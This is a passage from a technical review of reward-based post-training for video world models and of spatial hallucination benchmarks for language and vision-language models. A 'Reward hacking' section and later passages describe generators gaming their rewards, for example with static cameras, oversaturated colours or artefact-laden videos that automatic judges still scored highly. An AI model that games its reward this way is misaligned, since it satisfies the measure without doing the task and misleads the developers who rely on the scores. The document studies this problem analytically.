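A version of GRPO for flow-matching models trains the generator to increase the total reward. The main test reconstructs the scene from a finished video, renders it along the commanded camera path, and compares the rendering with the video. PSNR rose from 17.40 to 27.63 dB for a 1.3-billion-parameter generator, a roughly tenfold fall in squared error, and from 19.76 to 27.67 dB for a 14-billion-parameter one.

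This gain reflects both better consistency and better action following, because even a perfectly consistent video would score badly if it followed the wrong path. The original generators followed the paths poorly, and training reduced the small model's position error from 62.9 to 2.8 on one measure. A version trained with the shifted noise but without the 3D reward reached a PSNR of only 18.93 dB, so the noise alone accounts for little of the PSNR improvement. A consistency score that does not use the reconstruction rose from 0.974 to 0.989.

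In a blind study with 25 people and 30 prompts, participants preferred *World-R1* to the original model in 86 per cent of comparisons overall, 92 per cent for geometric consistency and 76 per cent for camera control. *World-R1* has the best evidence of all the methods that the camera follows the prompt.

The vision-language model's instructions partly conflict with that aim. They reserve the highest rating for scenes filmed in a full orbit and treat a simple pan or zoom as mediocre, although the training set includes commands to pan and move forward. A model that orbits when told to pan could raise this score, and only the path score would penalize it.

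### Following pixels forward and back

*ABot-3DWorld 0* (2026), from AMAP CV Lab, trains a generator of 360-degree video with a reward based on optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel moves between two frames. The program follows a pixel from one frame to a later one and back, then measures how far it ends up from where it started. If the forward flow moves a pixel 12 pixels to the right and the backward flow returns it by only 9, the error is 3 pixels. This method does not require reconstructing the scene. According to the paper, rewards based on reconstruction take a lot of computation and can favour blurred videos, which are easier to fit.

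On 100 held-out scenes, this training raised the PSNR between each video and its own 3D reconstruction from 34.11 to 35.30 dB and lowered LPIPS from 0.089 to 0.082. The gains are modest, but the original model was already fairly consistent because it received a 3D point cloud from the scene as input.

The flow cycle is a weaker test of geometry than the epipolar constraint. The reward penalises flicker, sudden appearances and anything else that breaks the tracking. But if a wall ripples like cloth and the program follows the ripples correctly in both directions, every pixel returns to its starting point, so the reward doesn't penalise the ripples, even though no rigid room could look like that.

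| Method | What the reward measures | How training uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Epipolar-DPO | Distance of matching points from epipolar lines, two frames at a time | DPO on fixed pairs |
| *VideoGPA* | Difference between the frames and one reconstructed scene | DPO on fixed pairs |
| *VGGRPO* | Agreement of depths across views, and smooth camera movement | GRPO on new samples |
| *World-R1* | Fit to a reconstruction, camera path, rating of a new view, predicted appeal | GRPO on new samples |
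| *ABot-3DWorld 0* | Return of pixels to their starting points, similarity to the original model's video | DiffusionNFT, another reinforcement learning method |

### Reward hacking

To keep the model from earning the reward with a still camera, Kupyn and colleagues add a term to the loss that rewards variation over time in the predicted clean video $\hat x$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{temp}} = -\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_{\text{time}}(\hat x)\big]$$

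The table shows how the weight $\lambda$ changes the result. The last column is VideoReward's preference over the original model.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Dynamic degree | Sampson error | Win rate, motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.751 | 0.190 | – |
| 0 | 0.627 | 0.127 | 71.5% |
| 0.001 | 0.710 | 0.131 | 69.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.860 | 0.192 | 23.5% |

Without the term, the model's error fell, but its videos had about a sixth less movement. The original DPO paper left open how over-optimising a reward would show up in DPO, and this is one example. VideoReward gave the stiller videos its highest rating, so it did not detect the problem. With a weight of 0.1, the model moved more than the original, but the whole gain in consistency disappeared.

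The paper's formula for $\hat x$ also seems to be wrong. It adds $(1-\tau)u_\theta$ to the noisy clip, which gives an estimate of the noise. Subtracting $\tau u_\theta$ instead would give an estimate of the clean video. The term did restore movement, so the code may well differ from the text.

Less movement is not always a sign of hacking. An and colleagues point out that dynamic degree is based on optical flow, so removing camera shake also lowers it. Kupyn and colleagues found slightly more change after training on another measure, which compares the first frame with the later ones. The losses of about 0.1 for Epipolar-DPO and *VideoGPA* on Wan2.2 are harder to attribute to less shake alone, because *VGGRPO* rewards smoothness directly and lost only 0.027.

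Du and colleagues try to remove static videos before training. Their filter adds up the camera's steps after dividing each by the average step. By this formula, any camera that moves at all gets a translation score of 1, far above the threshold of 0.001, so the filter as published would let through videos with very slow camera movement. Their CogVideoX model nevertheless did not lose movement. Its average optical flow rose from 10.3 to 11.2 when the first frame was given.

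*World-R1* uses two safeguards. The path score penalises a camera that stays still after a command to move. After every 100 training steps, the researchers also switch off the 3D reward for a while and train on prompts about moving things, such as waterfalls and dancers, using only the visual appeal score. Leaving out these phases raised the reconstruction PSNR from 27.63 to 27.89 dB but lowered the average score on VBench, a benchmark of general video quality, from 85.2 to 82.6. Wang and colleagues attribute this to rigid or near-static videos.

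*ABot-3DWorld 0* rewards similarity to the video that the frozen original model produces for the same input. This discourages a static camera if the camera moved in the original video, but it also preserves the original model's mistakes, because removing a false doorway, for example, would reduce the similarity.

Models can also exploit weaknesses in the program that finds matching points. When Kupyn and colleagues replaced SIFT with SEA-RAFT, a neural network for optical flow, the reward favoured oversaturated colours. VideoReward rated the resulting model's visual quality above the original's in 80 per cent of cases, more than with any other matcher. LightGlue, a learned matcher, found matches only in the clean parts of a damaged video, so the damage did not affect the score. Kupyn and colleagues therefore want matches across the whole frame, and they saw no comparable hacking with SIFT.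 Even SIFT can give a low error for an inconsistent video if the scene has repetitive textures or motion blur.

The clearest warning against relying on automatic scores comes from DRO, a training method that does not use a reference model. In the smaller experiment, it reached a Sampson error of 0.068, about half that of DPO and by far the lowest of any method, but its videos had strong artefacts and differed greatly from the original model's output. VideoReward, a learned judge, still scored them above the original's videos in 64.5 per cent of cases, the same share as for the model fine-tuned on winners. Neither score revealed the problem, so the researchers had to look at the videos to find it.

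### Some 3D scene or the real one

Even a reward that no model could hack would leave a gap between consistency and truth. Let $\text{render}(S, C)$ be the video of a scene $S$ along a camera path $C$, let $d$ be a measure of difference between videos, and let $S^*$ and $C^*$ be the real scene and the commanded path. For a generated video $x$,

$$\min_{S,\,C}\, d\big(x, \text{render}(S, C)\big) \;\le\; d\big(x, \text{render}(S^*, C^*)\big)$$

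The left side measures the video's inconsistency, which is small if at least one scene $S$ and path $C$ explain the video. The right side measures its inaccuracy. The left side is never larger than the right, because the real scene is one of the candidates on the left, but training that lowers the left side does not limit how large the right side can be. A path reward like the one in *World-R1* encourages $C$ to match the command but does not constrain $S$.

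Suppose a model generates two videos of the bare side wall in the room with the red chair. In one, the wall is bare but bends slightly as the camera turns. In the other, the wall has a doorway that doesn't exist, but the doorway stays perfectly in place. A geometric reward scores the doorway video higher, and DPO then makes it more probable relative to the other, so training on this pair favors a hallucination over a visible error. The same reward would have penalized the false doorway if it had flickered. Geometric rewards can therefore remove or reinforce false content, depending on which candidate is steadier.

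These checks also can't determine the size of a scene, because the images stay exactly the same if every distance in a room and every movement of the camera doubles. A robot that has to move forward one metre needs to know the room's true size. Kupyn and colleagues mention a later method, Geo-Align, that adds a reward based on estimated real-world scale, but the estimate comes from another 3D foundation model, not from a measurement of the room.

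None of these results compares the content of the generated scenes with real footage, so it is unknown how often training reinforces hallucinations. The reported PSNR values are calculated by comparing each video with a reconstruction of itself. *ABot-3DWorld 0* comes closest to testing accuracy because it shows real footage of some scenes next to the generated videos, but its published scores do not use that footage.

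## Rewards learned from human judgement

A video can earn a high geometric reward even if it is oversaturated or full of artefacts. A person would notice these faults, so developers also train world models on human preferences. People can't watch every video a model generates during training, so a reward model, a network trained to imitate human choices, scores the videos instead.

The usual procedure has four steps:

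1. Two world models generate a video from the same first image and the same commands.
2. Annotators who don't know which model made which video choose the better one or call a tie.
3. The reward model learns to predict these choices.
4. During post-training, the world model generates several videos of the same situation. The reward model compares them in pairs, and each video's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.

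The starting image and commands have to match, because annotators might otherwise choose the prettier scene or the easier camera movement.

### Comparing videos a few commands at a time

*WorldReward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language model with 9 billion parameters as a reward model for world models that take camera commands, such as a step forward or a turn to the left. A single command may affect only a few frames, which a vision-language model can easily miss in a long video, so *WorldReward* divides each pair of videos into chunks of four commands.

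For each chunk, the reward model receives six images: the source image from which both videos started, a grid with the start, middle and end of each action in both videos, and four images that each show the first and last frames of one action side by side. If the command was to move forward, objects in view should get larger between the two frames. If it was to tilt the camera up, objects should move down the frame while new content enters at the top.

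The reward model writes out its reasoning, then judges action following and visual quality separately. Visual quality covers stability over time, plausible motion and freedom from artefacts. A video wins overall if it wins more chunks than it loses, for example with three wins, two losses and a tie.

### How much of the training signal is human

Most of the labels behind *WorldReward* come from other AI models. The researchers generated 50,000 pairs of videos with eight model variants and selected about 100,000 chunks. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the reasoning and chose the winners. GPT-5.5 then inspected the images again and revised 42.1 per cent of the annotations. People reviewed only revised annotations, confirming 87 per cent of the revisions and rejecting the rest.

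In this pipeline, nobody chose a winner from scratch or checked the 57.9 per cent of annotations that GPT-5.5 left unchanged. Even if people reviewed every revision, their rejections affected fewer than 6 per cent of all annotations. About two thirds of the revisions changed only the wording of the reasoning, so GPT-5.5 changed the verdict in about 14 per cent of all annotations.

Human judgement has a much larger role in the test. The benchmark contains 760 pairs of videos made from new images and new camera paths. Three annotators judged each pair separately on action following, appearance and motion, and the majority decided. The table shows the percentage of answers on which each judge agreed with the annotators. With three possible answers, random guessing would score about 33%.

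| Judge | Action | Appearance | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WorldReward* | 77.6 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| *WorldReward*, trained without the human review | 75.8 | 80.5 | 71.5 |
| *WorldReward*, trained on Gemini's labels alone | 66.8 | 78.9 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.2 | 79.9 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.8 | 80.1 | 60.8 |
| Depth Anything 3 | 70.5 | – | – |
| HPSv3, trained on human choices between images | – | 73.7 | – |
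| The same 9-billion-parameter model before training | 48.4 | 48.3 | 43.8 |

The audit by GPT-5.5 improved agreement on action by 9 points. The human review added 1.8 points, or about 14 of the 760 pairs. *WorldReward* is therefore mainly distilled from two AI judges, though it agrees well with people.

Depth Anything 3, the best of the geometry estimators, matched people's judgements of action less often than GPT-5.5 did. It may still measure camera movement just as accurately, because a generated video has no recorded camera path to show whether the estimator or the annotators are wrong when they differ. It does appear to be weak on paintings and other artistic images, where its agreement with people fell to 39.3 per cent, compared with 73.8 per cent for *WorldReward*.

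### Training on win rates with DiffusionNFT

Suppose the world model generates $G$ versions of the next few seconds. The reward for version $i$ is

$$R_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\omega_{ij}$$

where $\omega_{ij}$ is 1 if version $i$ beats version $j$, one half for a tie and 0 for a loss. With four versions, one that beats two others and ties with the third earns 2.5/3, or 0.83. As in GRPO, the reward is only relative to the rest of the group.

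GRPO needs the probability of each output, which diffusion models can't easily compute. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, avoid this with a loss close to ordinary flow matching. The method works as follows:

1. A slowly updated copy of the model generates a group of samples, and the reward model scores them.
2. Each score becomes a number $q$ between 0 and 1. An average sample gets 0.5, a better one more and a worse one less.
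3. The method adds noise to a finished sample, as in pretraining. The true velocity $\epsilon - x$ is then known.
4. Training moves the model's velocity estimate towards the true velocity for good samples and away from it for bad ones.
5. The slow copy moves a little towards the trained model, and the cycle starts again.

Step 4 combines the copy's estimate $u_{\text{old}}$ and the trained model's estimate $u_\theta$ in two ways:

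$$u^{+} = (1-b)\,u_{\text{old}} + b\,u_\theta, \qquad u^{-} = (1+b)\,u_{\text{old}} - b\,u_\theta$$

$$\mathcal{L} = q\,\lVert u^{+} - (\epsilon - x)\rVert^2 + (1-q)\,\lVert u^{-} - (\epsilon - x)\rVert^2$$

The constant $b$ sets the size of the change. For a single sample, the loss is lowest at

$$u_\theta = u_{\text{old}} + \frac{2q-1}{b}\,\big(\epsilon - x - u_{\text{old}}\big)$$

For example, suppose $b = 1$, the old estimate is 1.0 and the true velocity is 1.4. A perfect sample ($q = 1$) moves the estimate to 1.4, an average sample leaves it at 1.0, and the worst possible sample ($q = 0$) moves it to 0.6.

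Zheng and colleagues found that training only on good samples, without the bad ones, made the model collapse. In their image-generation tests, the method was up to 25 times as efficient as a version of GRPO for flow-matching models.

### WorldCompass and a controlled comparison

*WorldReward* took its training procedure from *WorldCompass* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used DiffusionNFT to post-train HY-WorldPlay 1.5, a world model with eight basic commands for moving and turning the camera. The procedure generates the beginning of a video once, then produces and scores 16 versions of the next 16-frame clip. Scoring clips rather than whole videos shows which clip failed to follow its command. Scoring whole videos reduced accuracy on combined commands, such as moving forward and left at once, from 19.7 to 12.5 per cent.

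The project used two separate rewards. For action following, a 3D foundation model estimated the camera's path in the clip, and a program checked whether that path matched the commands. For visual quality, HPSv3 scored every fourth frame individually. The training labels therefore included no human judgements of world-model videos, only the judgements of images used to train HPSv3.

On videos of about 381 frames with combined commands, action accuracy rose from 19.7 to 54.8 per cent. According to the paper, most errors at lower accuracy are failures to carry out the command, while most errors at 50 to 60 per cent accuracy are late reactions to a new command. The algorithm mattered a great deal, since a form of GRPO reached only 20.0 per cent. It varied its samples by adding randomness during denoising, which changed the scenery but hardly affected the camera's movement.

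*WorldReward* then repeated this training with the same world model, data and algorithm, changing only the rewards. Action accuracy on the same long videos was 56.4 per cent, and the HPSv3 score rose from 0.73 to 1.02. Both measures also improved on shorter videos and simpler commands. The test uses an estimated camera path and HPSv3, the same kinds of signal on which *WorldCompass* trained, so it does not favour the new rewards.

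A blinded human study gave a more mixed result. Annotators made 600 judgements on 200 pairs of videos. On visual quality, they preferred the model trained with *WorldReward* 48.9 per cent of the time and the *WorldCompass* model 25.2 per cent. On action following, the split was 39.8 to 34.8 per cent. That difference is about 30 judgements and could be due to chance.

### When the two goals conflict

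In the training labels for *WorldReward*, the video that followed its commands better was labelled worse on visual quality in 43 per cent of chunks. Both projects tested the effect of rewarding only one of these two goals in training. The table shows action accuracy in per cent and the HPSv3 score for long videos with combined commands.

| Reward used | *WorldReward*: action | *WorldReward*: HPSv3 | *WorldCompass*: action | *WorldCompass*: HPSv3 |
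|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7 | −0.33 | 19.7 | −0.33 |
| Action only | 52.7 | 0.21 | 36.4 | −2.67 |
| Visual only | 27.8 | 0.89 | 11.5 | 1.01 |
| Both | 56.4 | 1.02 | 54.8 | 0.73 |

In *WorldCompass*, training with only the visual reward made the model generate attractive but static videos, and action accuracy fell below that of the untrained model. This is reward hacking, and HPSv3 can't penalise the lack of motion because it scores each frame separately. Training with only the action reward improved camera control but ruined the picture, which often made training collapse.

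*WorldReward* largely removes the conflict between visual quality and action accuracy. Its visual verdict also covers motion, so a video with too little movement should lose. Training on this verdict alone raised action accuracy by 8 points. Training on the action reward alone also improved the HPSv3 score, perhaps because one model produces both verdicts from the same images.

Adding the visual reward to the action reward raised accuracy by 3.7 points in *WorldReward* and by 18.4 points in *WorldCompass*. Better camera control may not explain all of this gain. *WorldReward* notes that a degraded picture makes the camera's movement harder to recognise. Some commands may therefore have counted as failures only because the 3D foundation model could not recover the camera's path.

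The experiments show that a preference for good-looking video can improve action following if the judge considers motion, but can worsen it otherwise. They do not measure whether the scene is correct.

### Reward models for robot video

Robot tasks give a judge more to check, because the instruction states what should happen to the objects. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOALIGN-R1*, scored 10,000 videos on a 10-point scale. Following the instruction counts for 3 points, and completing the task and obeying physics count for 2 each. Realistic contact, smoothness over time, and agreement between action and outcome count for 1 each.

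Of these videos, 5,000 came from generators, and people scored them. Another 3,550 were real recordings that the researchers deliberately damaged, for example by shuffling the frames, and scored by a fixed rule. The remaining 1,450 were undamaged recordings. People therefore supplied about half of the scores, a much larger share than in *WorldReward*.

A vision-language model with 8 billion parameters learned to predict the scores from the instruction, the first frame and eight frames of the video. It takes 2.8 seconds per video, so the researchers trained a much smaller network that can approximate its scores in about 20 milliseconds. GRPO used the small network's scores as the reward. To limit reward hacking, the researchers repeatedly scored new videos with the large model and updated the small one.

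On 50 held-out videos, the large model ordered 87.6 per cent of all possible pairs the way people did, compared with 73.8 per cent for GPT-4.1. Half of the videos were deliberately damaged recordings, which are probably easier to rank than the output of two good generators. The judge also receives only eight frames per video, so it can miss a brief contact between gripper and object.

The post-trained world model scored 8.52 out of 10, against 7.74 for the best competitor, but these scores come from the same judge that supplied the reward. In a small blinded study, people preferred its videos in 59.3 per cent of comparisons with *RLVR-World*, which trains on image error, and 14 per cent were ties.

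The comparison with real recordings is more informative. PSNR was 20.00 dB on one robot dataset and 19.72 dB on another, compared with 19.06 and 19.47 dB for *RLVR-World*. The reward doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the system also re-encodes its own output every few frames, which added 0.62 dB in a separate test. But in an experiment that varied only the reward, the judge's scores also led to a closer match with the recordings than rewards based on image metrics did. The judge scores a generated video without comparing it with the real recording, so this result suggests that a reward for plausibility can make predictions more accurate. However, the judge's training data included recordings from the same two datasets. Wu and colleagues did not test whether the improved model helps a robot to act.

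In *WorldPhy*, Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) relied on people for every score. Four annotators with robotics experience answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of roughly 2,000 generated videos. The questions included whether objects pass through one another, whether an object moves only when something touches it, and whether the video follows the instruction. GPT-6 Astra wrote explanations for the faults that people had marked, and people checked the explanations. After filtering, more than 12,000 ratings remained.

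The resulting reward model agreed with people on 73.7 per cent of 1,400 held-out ratings, compared with 71.1 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 66.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. A judge that always answered "no fault" would score 56 per cent, since that share of the ratings found none. When people chose between two videos, the reward model predicted their choice in 39 of 50 pairs, and in 38 of 50 pairs when the videos came from generators that were not in its training data.

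Agreement was lowest on support and motion, at 65.8 per cent, and also relatively low on contact, at 69.5 per cent. All 13 world models in the benchmark scored worst on these two criteria, which cover the errors that matter most for a grasp. In one example, a cup rises with the gripper despite a visible gap between them. A reward model that often misjudges such cases could reinforce false grasps. Chu and colleagues have not yet used theirs to train a world model.

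### Plausible videos and true ones

Someone who sees only the video can't know what the real environment contains. If the first image of the room doesn't show whether the side wall has a doorway, a person comparing two videos can only choose the wall that seems more likely or more attractive. A reward based on that choice favours plausible videos, whether or not they match the real room.

Some studies explicitly ask annotators to judge plausibility. *WorldLens* (2025) asks them whether a driving video looks like a real recording, so a convincing street with an invented side road could pass. Other studies mix correctness with appeal. *WorldReasonBench* (2026), which tests whether video generators predict the right outcome, combines three ratings from 1 to 5 into one score, weighting reasoning at 0.4 and consistency and aesthetics at 0.3 each. A video rated 3 for reasoning and 5 for the other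 two therefore scores 4.2, higher than the 3.8 given to a video rated 5 for reasoning and 3 for the other two.

Comparisons of whole models also show that better visual quality does not guarantee accuracy. In *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), the commercial generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the best visual quality, but specialised robot models were more than three times as good on trajectory accuracy. Self Forcing likewise improved single frames but not predictions of which actions succeed.

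People do notice many geometric and physical faults. For example, they rated videos from Epipolar-DPO more consistent than the original model's. In *Orbia* (2026), a benchmark of 3D consistency, 20 raters ranked videos from six models. The rank correlation between the models' human and automatic scores was 0.86 to 0.92 on each of six groups of tests. This shows that people can order models by consistency, though not that they judge each video correctly.

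People can also judge motion and outcome separately if researchers ask about each. Annotators for *MiraBench* rated 60.4 per cent of 210 robot videos as good or excellent for motion, but only 20.9 per cent as good or excellent for overall sense. In some videos with excellent motion, the robot never approached its target.

A judge's ability to detect falsehood depends largely on what they see besides the video. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026) describes a video in which a person should sit down while the camera faces away. The image is clean and the camera turns correctly, but the person is still standing when the camera returns. A judge would need the prompt to spot the error. For *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026), raters watched the input video before comparing two continuations, so they knew which objects should still exist. They gave the same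 answer on 93.5 per cent of repeated comparisons, so their judgements were stable, though not necessarily correct.

By this standard, *WorldReward* has a gap because its reward model receives the source image and the new clip during post-training, but not the clips in between. If a side wall was bare in an earlier clip and has a doorway in the new one, the reward model cannot detect the contradiction unless the doorway appears partway through the new clip. *WorldCompass* has a similar limitation. Its rewards do not directly penalise gradual drift or a failure to remember places, which is partly why its developers kept training short.

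Replacing people with a vision-language model can make the problem worse. *WMEval* (2026) had three people and a vision-language model rate how well videos matched the described scene, using the same questions and a scale from 0 to 3. It then combined the ratings into an overall score for each source of videos. Reference videos from a game engine scored 0.90 from people and 0.92 from the vision-language model, while videos from the world model Matrix-Game 3.0 scored 0.51 and 0.73. The two rankings of models were similar, but the vision-language model was far more lenient towards flawed videos.

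Few studies compare human choices directly with the truth. In *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models* (2026), 21 volunteers chose the more physically plausible of two videos, and they generally favoured the models with lower measured rollout error. However, the study selected pairs with a large difference in error, so the result shows only that people can see differences that large.

The robot results in *ROBOALIGN-R1* suggest that the two goals coincide when the inputs largely determine the outcome. The world model received the first frame and the robot's actions, which leave few possible outcomes on a tabletop, so a plausible video is likely to be close to the true one. Many more outcomes are possible when a camera turns towards an unseen part of a room. None of these studies ran the decisive test, which would show people a true video and an equally sharp false one from the same starting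 image and commands, without the recording to compare against, and count how often they choose the true one.

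## False spatial statements by language and vision-language models

A model that answers in words states its spatial claims explicitly, so a program with the room's layout can check whether "the chair is left of the table" is true. The text and web-page tests in *RLVR-World* could count invented changes for the same reason. A test of a generated video has to infer from pixels, tracked objects or human ratings whether a doorway or a grasp is false.

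Let $c$ be the share of questions a model answers correctly, $f$ the share it answers falsely, and $a$ the share on which it declines to answer:

$$c + f + a = 1$$

Accuracy is $c$ and the hallucination rate is $f$. If a test does not let the model decline to answer, then $f = 1 - c$, and some of the false answers are forced guesses. If the test lets the model decline, $f can fall because the model declines more often, even if $c$ does not rise. Many studies of spatial hallucination report only $c$.

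### Claims about a fully specified world

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) turns the reference-world definition of Liu and colleagues into a benchmark. Besides the reference world, the definition includes a view function, which determines how much of the world the model sees, and a conflict policy, which determines which source counts when two disagree. In the benchmark, for example, an agent's own observations outrank information from a signpost. The researchers can change one part and keep the others fixed, for instance by presenting the same room as a list of objects or as a grid of characters.

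The benchmark has three text-based environments. The gridworld has 33 hand-built levels and 839 questions, and some levels contain rivers that carry objects along or floods that block the way. The chess questions use positions from real puzzles, and a chess engine computes the answers. The 529 terminal questions are about recordings of GPT-4o-mini working on software tasks in Linux. GPT-5.4 wrote these questions from the recorded commands and files and rated how answerable they were, so their answer key is less certain than one computed by a simulator.

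The questions fall into five categories:

- Perception: how many blue balls are in view?
- Memory: what was in a room that the agent has left?
- Causality: which tiles will still be passable after the water rises?
- Uncertainty: what is in a sealed room that nobody has entered?
- Compound: a question that combines evidence from several rooms or sources.

The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for two of the strongest models tested, both with extended reasoning. The chess test has no uncertainty questions because the board is always fully specified.

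| Environment and model | Perception | Memory | Causality | Uncertainty | Compound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 5.9 | 25.3 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| Gridworld, Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 25.2 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| Chess, GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | – | 0.0 |
| Chess, Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.7 | 2.1 | 48.0 | – | 6.0 |
| Terminal, GPT-5.5 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 23.1 | 1.9 |
| Terminal, Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.5 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 39.4 | 9.4 |

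GPT-5.5 rarely misreads what it is shown. It is weak on causality in the gridworld but on uncertainty in the terminal, so a general weakness in causal reasoning can't explain its results. The gridworld's causal levels are unusual in that they all use the longest text format, which adds earlier observations, and several contain a notice board. Even an accurate board could increase errors. Without extended reasoning, Opus 4.6 answered 42.0 per cent of questions wrongly on one level with a correct board and 28.4 per cent on the same level without it.

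Liu and colleagues interpret the terminal result as a failure to abstain when the evidence is insufficient. That may be only part of the explanation, because in both uncertainty questions they print from this environment, the right answer is that the evidence contradicts a claim, not that it is insufficient.

### Where extra reasoning helps

The researchers also varied how much the models could reason before answering. The table shows wrong answers in per cent.

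| Model and questions | No extended reasoning | Medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, gridworld, perception | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, gridworld, causality | 19.7 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, terminal, causality | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.5, chess, all questions | 48.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5, terminal, perception | 18.1 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.5, terminal, uncertainty | 19.2 | 23.1 |

Reasoning almost eliminated GPT-5.5's errors in chess, where the model has to track pieces over dozens of moves. Part of this gain may come from having more tokens to work with, since models without extended reasoning had only 256 for the whole answer. Reasoning made Sonnet 4.6 worse on causal questions in the gridworld, and its error rate reached 27.1 per cent with the largest reasoning budget. Liu and colleagues suggest that a longer simulation gives the model more chances to invent a plausible intermediate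 state. The rise in GPT-5.5's errors on uncertainty was about four questions, and the error rate fell to 15.7 per cent with a high reasoning budget.

The researchers also asked the questions during a walk through the gridworld, in a running conversation, instead of presenting each state on its own. GPT-5.5's overall error rate fell from 40.7 to 27.4 per cent. Errors fell most in uncertainty and causality, but rose by 2 points in perception. The researchers attribute the improvement to feedback from acting. But another model always chose the route, so the improvement may come from the conversational history rather than from acting.

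### Recalling facts about a city

A model asked which library is in Beijing has to recall the answer from training, whereas a question about a gridworld room comes with a description of the room. *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tests this recall of geographic facts. Its benchmark, GeoHaluBench, starts from a knowledge graph built from OpenStreetMap and Foursquare data. The graph records places, areas and roads, how they connect, and attributes such as a road's length.

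A program turns entries from the graph into multiple-choice questions, 2,100 for each city. Each wrong option represents one type of hallucination. In one example, the model must pick the real place in Beijing from an invented café, an actual library and "none of the other options". Choosing the café counts as fabrication, and choosing "none" counts as omission because the library exists. Other questions test false relations, such as an intersection between two roads that do not cross, and false attributes.

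Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of 20 models on the Beijing questions, answered 50.3 per cent correctly, compared with 35.5 per cent for random guessing. The ratio of omissions to fabrications was higher than the researchers expected, which they take as a sign that the models lack knowledge rather than tend to invent.

To reduce these errors, Wang and colleagues adapted Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of the pairs that DPO needs. For an answer $y$ to a question $x$, KTO uses the same log-ratio as DPO:

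$$r = \log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

It then computes a value, which is high if a good answer has become more probable or a bad one less probable:

$$v = \begin{cases}\sigma\big(\beta\,(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if the answer is good}\\[2pt] \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if the answer is bad}\end{cases}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same function as in DPO, and $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the two models. Leaving aside two constants that weight good and bad answers, the loss is $1 - v$.

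The constant $\beta$ controls how soon the model stops learning from an answer. For a good answer with $r = z_0$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $r$ is five times as large with $\beta = 0.5$ as with $\beta = 0.1$. Once $r - z_0$ reaches 20, the gradient is almost zero with $\beta = 0.5$, but with $\beta = 0.1$ it is still about 40 per cent of its size at $r = z_0$. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the model move further from the reference model.

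Standard KTO uses one $\beta$ for all the data. The new method, DynamicKTO, uses 0.1 for questions about whether places exist, 0.3 for relations and 0.5 for attributes. The rationale is that models are worst at telling real places from invented ones and best at telling true attributes from false ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B on a version of the benchmark that adds the option "cannot determine". SimPO and ORPO are preference methods that work without a reference model.

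| Training | Places | Relations | Attributes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 36.2 | 28.4 | 35.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.3 | 35.7 | 29.6 | 34.5 |
| DPO | 41.8 | 37.7 | 29.2 | 36.2 |
| KTO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 43.3 | 39.1 | 30.0 | 37.5 |
| SimPO | 43.7 | 39.3 | 31.2 | 38.1 |
| ORPO | 43.8 | 43.2 | 36.8 | 41.3 |
| DynamicKTO | 57.2 | 42.6 | 46.0 | 48.6 |

The paper's headline improvement of 29.6 per cent is the relative gain in accuracy over the best KTO run, from 37.5 to 48.6 per cent. The share of wrong or missing answers fell by less in relative terms, from 62.5 to 51.4 per cent. The supervised run used data from an earlier project on urban knowledge, so comparing against it doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

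It is also unclear why DynamicKTO works. It uses the same $\beta$ for questions about places as the best KTO run, yet it scored 14 points higher on them. Among the runs with a single $\beta$, 0.1 gave the best accuracy on all three types of question, including those for which DynamicKTO uses a larger $\beta$. The gain must come from mixing $\beta$ values or from some other difference between the runs.

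Both false answers and choosing "cannot determine" lower accuracy on this version of the benchmark, so lower accuracy does not necessarily mean more hallucination. Qwen2.5-7B scored 38.8 per cent without this option and 18.1 per cent with it, and much of the difference is presumably due to refusals. Llama-3.1-8B seldom refused, so its gain from DynamicKTO probably includes a reduction in false answers. Some of that gain may come from new knowledge, since the training statements came from the same knowledge graph as the test, although no training example was identical to a test question. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 69.2 to 63.8 per cent.

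Wang and colleagues also applied DynamicKTO to CityGPT, a model trained for urban tasks, and found that its recall improved but its spatial reasoning did not. Its accuracy on GeoHaluBench rose from 34.5 to 43.8 per cent, while its accuracy on two sets of spatial reasoning questions fell from 84.4 to 80.4 per cent and from 64.6 to 61.6 per cent.

### When the picture itself is misleading

Vision-language models can make false statements even about what is in view. Several remedies require no further training, such as changing which parts of the image the model attends to or checking relations on which it has low confidence. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Geo3R*, tried four of them on LLaVA-1.5, with 500 questions for each of six spatial tasks. Without a remedy, the model was right 44.5 per cent of the time, slightly below the 45.8 per cent expected from random guessing. The remedies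 changed its accuracy by between −0.7 and +1.6 percentage points. AdaptVis was the most successful, but its gain came from questions about whether objects face each other, and it did worse on several other kinds of question.

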